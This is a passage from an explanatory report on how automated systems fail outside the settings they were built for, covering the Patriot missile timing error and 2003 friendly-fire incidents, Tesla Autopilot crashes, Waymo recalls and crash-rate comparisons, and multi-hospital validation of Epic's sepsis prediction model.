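These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At 3,750 mph, the shift after 100 hours would be closer to 575 metres. Either distance is far too large, because the system could no longer track a Scud once the gate had moved by half its size, which happened after about 20 hours.

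Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so an error that affects both times almost equally should disappear when the computer subtracts one from the other. Skeel found that the error remained because a software update was incomplete. During the conflict, programmers had changed the software to cope with fast missiles and added a more accurate way of converting the time. The program needed this conversion in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them, so the computer was subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one. The error grew large because the system ran for a long time, and it affected tracking because the system had been only partly adapted to its new targets.

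On February 11, two weeks before the failure, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials thought the Israelis' long running times were unusual, but they corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. They did not use the data to work out how long a battery could run before it failed. On February 21 they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail.

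On February 25, a battery protecting the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours. It failed to track an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. Until then, crews could have removed the error by restarting the computer every few hours. Each restart took 60 to 90 seconds.

GAO concluded that a software problem caused the failure. Its account suggests that a one-line instruction specifying a number of hours could also have prevented it. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so neither fixing the software nor adding the instruction would necessarily have saved the soldiers.

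### Patriot in 2003: few missiles and many friendly aircraft

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks, in which crews would have little time to think. The system worked largely automatically, and the Army trained its operators to trust the software. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged this a poor match for the war that followed. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

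Patriot did its main job well. The board counted eight of its nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, and about 60 Patriot units were monitoring the sky. They may have had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very low error rate could be deadly. False alarms had become the main danger, as they do when a medical test screens for a rare disease.

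Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait on March 22. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several protections failed together. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

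A friendly aircraft should answer an electronic challenge called identification friend or foe (IFF). The Tornado did not, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for another form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery's crew therefore had only a limited picture of the air traffic around them. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

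The British inquiry listed the crew's training as a contributing factor. The training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered general threats more than false alarms. The US Army reached a similar view of its crews. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing that said officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft "have atrophied".

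The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot classified as a ballistic missile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a later study by the Center for Naval Analyses, which found that the operator had approved the recommendation to fire without checking the available information for himself.

#### The comparison with Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's similar defence system for ships. Both can classify an aircraft or missile as friendly, unknown or hostile, and both can fire automatically unless somebody stops them. The Army and Navy prepared their crews differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said that Army training relied on "rote drills". On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify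 a contact, and Navy training stresses that the equipment may be wrong and that people are responsible for the decision.

In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a mode that required a person to approve each shot, but this check gave little protection. Kahn and colleagues attribute the crews' approvals to automation bias, which their training had encouraged.

The Navy's approach has failed too. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a military aircraft descending. They might not have fired if they had trusted the system more.

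The comparison shows that organisations can use similar machines in very different ways, but it can't show which way is safer because it rests on a handful of incidents in different wars, on land and at sea. Some of the evidence for the Navy's caution comes from a 1991 training manual, three years after the *Vincennes* disaster. Under the same passage, sailors who are short of time must assume that a contact is an enemy if they cannot get the right IFF response, a rule that would not have protected the Tornado.

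The Defense Science Board recommended repairing IFF, improving the links between air-defence systems and giving Patriot's operators more control. Brookings reports that the Army has since required crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Crews may still engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically, and typically do. Patriot had classified the F/A-18 and the Tornado as these kinds of missile, so the new rule helps only if the computer correctly identifies aircraft.

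### Tesla Autopilot: a motorway feature on roads with cross traffic

Autopilot keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. It is a level 2 system on SAE's scale of driving automation, which means the driver must watch the road the whole time. According to Tesla's owner's manual, it was designed for limited-access highways, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps, and for areas with clear lane markings and no cross traffic. But drivers could turn it on wherever the car could detect adequate lane markings.

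On May 7, 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The road had four lanes and a grassy median, but it also had intersections and private driveways. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Autopilot's software did not restrict it to particular classes of road.

Almost three years later, on March 1, 2019, a very similar crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) counts 34 side roads and driveways along the surrounding five miles of highway. The driver was on his usual route to work before sunrise. He set the cruise control to 69 mph in a 55 mph zone, and turned on the automatic steering about 10 seconds before the crash.

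A truck slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, and pulled out across the highway at about 11 mph. Autopilot's camera did not track the truck consistently. The automatic brakes would act only if the camera and radar both detected the same object, which never happened. Tesla told the investigators that neither the brakes nor the collision warning was designed for crossing traffic. The car detected no pressure on the steering wheel for the last 7.7 seconds before the crash. At the speed the car was travelling, it would have shown a warning only after about 25 seconds without pressure, or nearly half a mile. The driver did not brake or steer. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed him.

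The NTSB named the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention as the probable causes, and attributed the inattention to overreliance on automation. It found that Tesla had contributed by letting the driver disengage and by not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. It also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, for having no way to check that manufacturers set such limits.

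#### Whether the car should restrict where the feature works

After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for. It cited research and its own earlier investigations showing that people are poor at monitoring automation. A warning in a manual does not change that, but a modern car can detect what kind of road it is on, so the manufacturer can block the feature on roads it wasn't designed for. The agency judged the other five companies' responses acceptable, but Tesla did not formally reply.

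During the investigation of another fatal crash (Mountain View, California, 2018), Tesla argued that limits of this kind do not apply to level 2 systems, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It considered Autopilot safe on both divided and undivided roads if the driver stays attentive and ready to take over.

Tesla and the NTSB agree that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time, but they disagree about whether a manufacturer may rely on drivers being attentive. Tesla's claim may well be true of attentive drivers, but it does not establish how many drivers stay attentive after the car has steered itself without trouble for weeks. The Williston and Delray Beach crashes indicate that drivers stop paying attention often enough to cause deaths, and Tesla itself had said which roads the feature was for. Restricting the feature to those roads would,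 however, also take it away from careful drivers elsewhere, and it would not help a driver who stops paying attention on a suitable motorway. The investigators did not estimate how many crashes a restriction would prevent.

#### Recalls and lawsuits

After the Williston crash, NHTSA examined whether Autopilot and the automatic brakes worked as designed, and at first saw little to correct. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), its report on the inquiry, records that it closed the case in January 2017. NHTSA later told the NTSB that it had no plans to check for restrictions on use, and would act if it found a defect or a system that "did not perform as designed". This approach misses cases like the two Florida crashes, in which the brakes did not respond to a crossing truck, something they were never designed to detect.

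The regulator later became more critical. As Kahn and colleagues recount, NHTSA examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts, further checks when the driver turns on automatic steering, and eventual suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention. These measures mainly address attention, and Tesla's list did not include blocking automatic steering on roads with cross traffic. NHTSA opened a new investigation into the update in April 2024.

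In April 2019, a driver in Florida bent down to pick up his phone while his Tesla was on Autopilot. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing a 22-year-old woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court in July 2026 to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, arguing that excessive awards discourage useful innovation.

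Tesla also faces a class action over its advertising. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* describes the company's argument that nothing proves every buyer in the case saw the statement at issue.

### How far an accident can be generalised

Investigators' certainty about what happened depends partly on what the system recorded. The Ariane inquiry recovered both guidance units, read their memories and reproduced the failure in a simulation. There was less evidence at Dhahran because the Patriot had no internal recorder, and US commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared causing a shutdown. GAO relied instead on Army analyses, the code and the battery's running time. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what went wrong in 2003.

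Good records can also show that an automated system was not at fault. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Detailed accounts like these can show who knew about a limit beforehand. Ariane's engineers knew that the conversion was unprotected, the Army knew that Patriot's accuracy declined over time, and Tesla had printed Autopilot's limits in its manual. In each case, this knowledge did not change how people used or tested the system. Surveys, rather than crash reports, are needed to find out whether most Tesla owners know those limits.

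Investigators also start with an accident, so they seldom learn how often the same behaviour causes no harm. About 25,500 vehicles a day used the highway at Delray Beach. Some of them were probably Teslas on Autopilot that arrived safely, but nobody counted them. The crash therefore shows one way Autopilot can fail on such a road, but not whether driving there with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. Inquiries into reused software have the same limitation, because they are held only after the software fails.

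Knowing the outcome also makes the fatal mistake look more obvious than it was. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board acknowledged that reviewers had dealt with thousands of potential problems and that errors of this type are hard to spot. The British inquiry thought that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited a little longer to fire. But the crew could not have known that, and if the target had been a missile, waiting might have killed them.

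To find out how much a new setting raises the risk, researchers need records of uneventful use as well as accidents. Operators of driverless taxis have such records, because they log the miles their vehicles drive.

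## Fleet records: driverless taxis in new cities and on new roads

A driverless taxi company owns its cars and runs much the same software in all of them. When it enters a new city or starts using a new type of road, it can count the problems per mile driven. Most of the public evidence concerns Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company runs driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas.

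### How a taxi stays inside its domain

Waymo describes its cars as level 4 on SAE's scale of driving automation. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a level 4 car does all the driving, but only within specific areas or conditions, and it must manage failures and stop safely by itself. Tesla relies on the driver to notice that a road is unsuitable for Autopilot. An empty taxi has nobody in it to notice this, so its operator has to build the limits into the car and the service.

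The simplest limit is a geofence, a boundary on the map that the car uses to plan its routes. The company can also remove individual roads from the map or suspend service in bad weather. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles. For a company like Waymo, a recall means reporting a safety defect to the regulator and correcting it, usually without bringing the cars into a garage.

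Such restrictions work only if the company can predict the danger. Otherwise the car has to detect the water or the closed lane on arrival and respond safely. In the flood, the car detected the danger but responded badly. The usual fallback is to stop, though a stopped car in a freeway lane is also a hazard. In unclear situations, the car can also contact a remote assistant, a person who gives it information or advice.

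Officials can also change the boundary at short notice. Sierra Daily News reports that under California's 2026 rules, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter and that any car already inside must leave.

### Adding a city or a type of road

Waymo expands in steps that include closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In California, it also needs the DMV to approve its operational design domain and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to let it charge passengers.

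On November 21, 2025, the California DMV greatly expanded the area where it permits Waymo's robotaxis. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* describes the old area as the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north, and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south. The CPUC (2026) approved a Waymo filing on August 14, 2026, more than six months after receiving it.

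Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) says that only the geographic areas differ from the version the DMV approved in March 2025. The other descriptions, including road types and conditions, are unchanged and cover two different vehicles, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai. Adding places without changing these descriptions makes sense if the new streets resemble the old ones. But a list of road types and weather conditions may leave out other local differences, such as how road crews set out cones or how police direct traffic.

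Freeways were a larger change. Fox News reports that Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025. It later added Miami and Austin. A freeway has no pedestrian crossings or traffic lights, but cars travel much faster on it, and roadworks can change the layout overnight.

### School buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation into the incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

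In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the problem to a software change, though the new city was an obvious possible cause because the Atlanta service had opened only that summer. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking "priority vehicles" such as buses. On August 20, 2025, the company released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. A car running this version would sometimes stop for a school bus, determine that it was in the bus's way, and drive on.

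The cars already had a feature for giving way to buses, but Waymo says the fault appeared only with the August release. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had run that software. If Waymo's explanation is right, the fault could have occurred wherever the cars met school buses, including in cities where they had driven for years. The company installed a fix between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

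A letter listed 19 incidents with school buses in Austin and included a request that Waymo stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had done so. Stopping at those times would have temporarily narrowed the cars' domain while engineers looked for the cause.

On January 12, 2026, almost two months after Waymo had finished installing the correction, another of its cars was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant wrongly answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but its preliminary account describes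 a different problem from the one in the recall, because this car stopped correctly and drove on only after a wrong answer from a person who was supposed to make it safer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post about the agency's filing, notes that the public version does not show the total and reports Waymo's reply that the company has had no citations since March.

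The update may have helped even if most incidents came after it, because only eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the end of the update, and the later period was probably much longer. For example, if there were 24 incidents in those eight weeks and 30 in the next 30 weeks of school, most would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen from three to one. But the incidents continued, so either the update did not fully correct the August software or there was at least one other cause, as the January incident suggests.

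The evidence so far points mainly to a fault shared by the cars in every city and to a weak human safeguard, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the new cities. Austin may have had more incidents because its streets or buses were harder for the cars to handle, or it may have detected more of them. The bus in the January incident had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, and a school district without them would probably miss many cases.

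### Freeway construction zones

On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking closed freeway ramps and into construction zones. The roadworks had been planned, so Waymo could have known about them. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' response to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles.

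In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two reasons for the behaviour. The cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and they sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The update helped the cars recognise the zones, gave the zones higher priority, and slowed the cars if they might be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and expanded remote assistance. It began returning to freeways on June 25.

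The new setting that seems to have mattered here was the freeway, not the city. Waymo had driven in Phoenix and San Francisco for years, but its public freeway service was only about five months old when the Phoenix incidents began. The recall also covers systems dating back to March 2022, whereas the school bus recall begins with one software release. This suggests that the cars had the weakness long before Waymo offered freeway rides, and that it became a hazard when they started to encounter closed lanes at freeway speeds, where a car that misjudges a row of cones has less time to stop than on a slow street.

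Closed-lane incidents continued after the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, none of which caused a collision or injury. In one of the cases that most concerned the California DMV, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. In another, a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

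On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. A DMV spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* said these incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction.

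Waymo announced a second freeway recall on November 20, this time of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo has no final remedy yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways. It had also responded to the flood by narrowing the domain in which its cars operate. This is quick and doesn't require engineers to understand the fault fully, but passengers lose part of the service.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) covers both this recall and another announced the same day, for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Police do this on ordinary streets too, so keeping the cars off freeways would not have solved that problem.

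### Cruise and the articulated bus

In 2023 a driverless taxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit an articulated bus (one with two sections joined by a flexible connection). Missy Cummings of George Mason University cited the crash at a National Academies workshop in June 2024. The National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025) summarises her argument that Cruise had expanded to San Francisco without training its cars sufficiently on such buses. She concluded that nobody should assume a system developed for one context will work in another, and that a new context requires more data.

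Her conclusion is sensible, but the crash is not a clear example of it. Cruise had its headquarters in San Francisco and had tested cars there for years, so articulated buses were not new to the company. Its software may instead have been poor at predicting how a vehicle with a joint in the middle would move. That fault would have existed in every city but gone unnoticed in those without such buses. Either way, a company can reduce the risk by listing the unusual vehicles in a city and testing its cars against each before it carries passengers.

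### Crash rates compared with human drivers

By Waymo's own figures, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over "rider-only" miles, those driven without a human driver in the car. When Waymo announced the school bus recall in December 2025, it also said that it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (about 92% fewer), according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

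A reader checking a percentage like this needs to know which miles and crashes the company counted and which human drivers it used as the benchmark. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier study by Kusano and colleagues, who compared 7.14 million rider-only miles of Waymo driving with benchmarks they had constructed for human drivers. The basic method is to count crashes of one type, divide by the miles driven, and do the same for people driving in similar places. If the human figures included fast rural roads and the taxis drove only in cities, some of the difference would come from the roads.

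Lin and colleagues consider this kind of study stronger evidence than a bare count of crashes. But they point out that the company has an interest in the result, and that outsiders may be unable to make an equally good comparison because the company has the most complete record of its miles and failures. They recommend transparent methods and, where feasible, independent replication.

Even an accurate rate is an average over the roads the cars used. The numbers below are invented to show how much this can matter.

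| Type of road | Share of miles | Taxi crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 95% | 1 | 5 |
| Freeways | 5% | 4 | 2 |
| All roads | 100% | 1.15 | 4.85 |

Overall, these taxis crash 76% less often than human drivers, but on freeways they are twice as dangerous. If the company moved half its driving to freeways, its overall advantage would shrink to 29%, even with the same software.

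Nobody outside Waymo can tell from the overall percentages whether its real figures include a difference like this. Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, four months before the company offered freeway rides to the public, so the early record is probably a poor guide to safety on freeways. The same caution applies to snow, and to cities such as London, where traffic keeps to the left and Waymo has been preparing a service.

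Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. None of the school bus and freeway incidents described in the recalls involved a collision, so they did not count towards Waymo's crash rate. Waymo's cars may well crash much less often than human drivers on the roads they have used, and the DMV may also have been right to keep them away from freeway workers.

### Deriving the operating conditions from data

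Experts usually write an operational design domain early in a project, when they may not know which combinations of conditions will matter. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the domain afterwards from recorded data. The researchers, at the German Aerospace Center, tested the method on synthetic data and on an aviation problem. A taxi example shows why they wanted a new method.

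Suppose a company has records of its cars driving at up to 65 mph in dry weather and at up to 25 mph in heavy rain. A simple approach would be to plot speed against rainfall and draw the smallest outline that encloses all the points and has no dents. That outline would include driving at 45 mph in moderate rain, which none of the cars had done.

Christensen and colleagues instead give each recorded condition a small zone of influence. A new condition scores 1 if it matches a recorded one exactly, and the score falls towards 0 with distance. Their formula combines the scores from all N recorded conditions:

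α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If a new condition gets a score of 0.5 from one recorded condition, 0.4 from another and almost nothing from the rest, its combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The new condition belongs to the domain if its combined score is at or above a threshold. Engineers decide how often they can accept wrongly excluding a condition that belongs, then use records they have set aside to find the threshold that matches. They can also supply examples known to lie outside the domain. If one of these scores too high, the method shrinks the zone that contributes most to its score, and repeats this until every outside example scores low enough.

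A car could use such a map to detect that it was leaving familiar conditions. But the map depends on which measurements the engineers include and which records someone decides belong inside it. The school bus incident in Austin took place in daylight, on a dry road with a 35 mph limit, so it would have fallen well inside a domain based on light, weather and speed. The method also ignores how often a condition was recorded, so a single drive can extend the domain as much as a thousand identical drives. That may be acceptable for describing where a system has operated, but one uneventful drive is little evidence that the system is safe there.

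### What fleet records can and cannot show

Waymo's records showed cars entering construction zones and passing school buses before any of those cars hit anyone. The dates in such records can also help identify the cause of a fault, for example by showing whether it began with a software release or with a new type of road.

Some public records are much less useful for comparisons. Companies testing cars in California have had to report disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. But as Lin and colleagues explain, companies choose different routes and conditions, so a company that tests on easy streets may report fewer disengagements than a safer rival. NHTSA also collects reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, but several reports may describe the same crash. The reports also don't include the miles driven, and a fleet that doubles in size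 will probably report more crashes even if each car becomes somewhat safer.

Rates per mile can also mislead. Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week, so their 12 citations for passing school buses over about seven weeks come to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus, so this rate doesn't show how often the cars fail when they encounter one. A more useful figure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally, compared with the same share for human drivers in the same city.

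A company could test whether a new city made its cars less safe by running one version of its software in old and new cities during the same weeks and comparing the number of mistakes per school bus or closed lane the cars met. Waymo probably has most of the data needed for this comparison, but its filings for the school bus recall and the June freeway recall don't include one.

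## Measurement: one clinical tool at several hospitals

Hospitals can make the kind of comparison that Waymo's filings lack. Many use the same prediction software, and each keeps its own records of who fell ill and when. Researchers can run the same external validation at several hospitals, comparing a product's predictions with what happened to the patients, to see how much its accuracy depends on the setting.

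Most of these studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC summarizes performance across all possible alarm thresholds, the scores at which the software could be set to alert staff. It doesn't depend on how common the condition is, so a model can have a high AUROC even when most of its alarms are false.

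### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise as it develops. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

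Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital and got 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alarm for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had or developed sepsis. Since 7% of all stays involved sepsis, random alarms would have been right 7% of the time. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

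Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first. As Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the study's threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic added that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

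A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but increased the share of cases the model missed, which was already two-thirds. It would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Version 1 also used fixed weights, so a hospital could adjust its alarms but could do little to improve how the model ranked patients.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, pointed out that hospitals bill in different ways and that clinicians miss sepsis. His team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the CDC, the US public health agency, and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise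 and not the one that matters to patients.

The timing matters because version 1 used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the patient's score may rise, and the model then seems to predict something the doctor already knows. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment. It also cites a study that used diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

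The Michigan study can't show how much accuracy the model lost by moving to a new hospital, because the definition of sepsis changed at the same time. A later study compared the model's performance across nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. These patients may have abnormal test results for many reasons, which would make sepsis harder to detect. But the three factors probably occur together, and nine hospitals are too few to separate their effects.

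### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and Epic trained it to predict sepsis under the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection. A hospital can retrain this version on its own records. Dutta and colleagues describe how Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, did so. Epic specified the type of model and its inputs. The hospitals' staff matched each input to the corresponding entry in their records and trained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023. A hospital also has to choose its alarm threshold, which, like retraining, is a form of local tuning.

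In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 visits at four health systems, each of which had retrained version 2 of the model before using it. Michigan and Oregon each contributed a large academic hospital that takes complex cases. Emory, in Atlanta, contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth, in Cleveland, contributed a large public-service hospital. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the cutoff score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

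| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that caught 60% of cases | Visits without sepsis wrongly flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but a larger share of the alarms was correct in Oregon (a higher positive predictive value) because sepsis was more than three times as common there. For every 1,000 visits, the model would give about 38 correct alarms and 110 false ones in Oregon, compared with 11 correct and 43 false at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon and the error rates had stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been correct.

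A hospital that wants few false alarms per nurse might still prefer MetroHealth's result, because there were far fewer alarms there in total. A doctor deciding whether to act on a particular alarm would have slightly more reason to do so in Oregon, but the AUROC doesn't measure either difference.

### Borrowing another hospital's threshold

Over the four months of the study, 1,345 visits at Michigan involved sepsis, and a threshold of 14 would have caught about 807 of them, or 60%. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, patients whose highest score was between 14 and 36 would not have set off an alarm, so the hospital would almost certainly have caught fewer cases. For example, if the score never reached 37 in a third of those 807 visits, Michigan would have missed another 269 cases and caught only 40% of the total.

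If Emory had copied Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have caught more cases but raised more false alarms. Emory had 52,540 visits without sepsis in two months, so wrongly flagging another 1% of them would have added about 525 false alarms.

The direction of these changes follows from how a threshold works, but their size is unknown because the one-third figure is invented and the published table gives each site's results only at its own threshold. The researchers also chose 60% to make the sites comparable, and the hospitals may have set their actual alarms differently.

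Retraining may itself have made the thresholds differ. Each site had its own version of the model, so a score of 14 may not have meant the same thing at Michigan as at Emory. A hospital that retrains such a model has to recheck its threshold, even if the old one worked well.

One threshold may not suit a whole hospital either. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all patients together, but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department.

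### What local tuning repaired and what it left

Version 1 ran silently while version 2 produced the alarms at the four health systems, so Wong and colleagues could compare both on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Version 2 was better at every site. The gap in AUROC between the best and worst sites shrank from 0.19 to 0.10, although version 2's highest positive predictive value was still twice its lowest.

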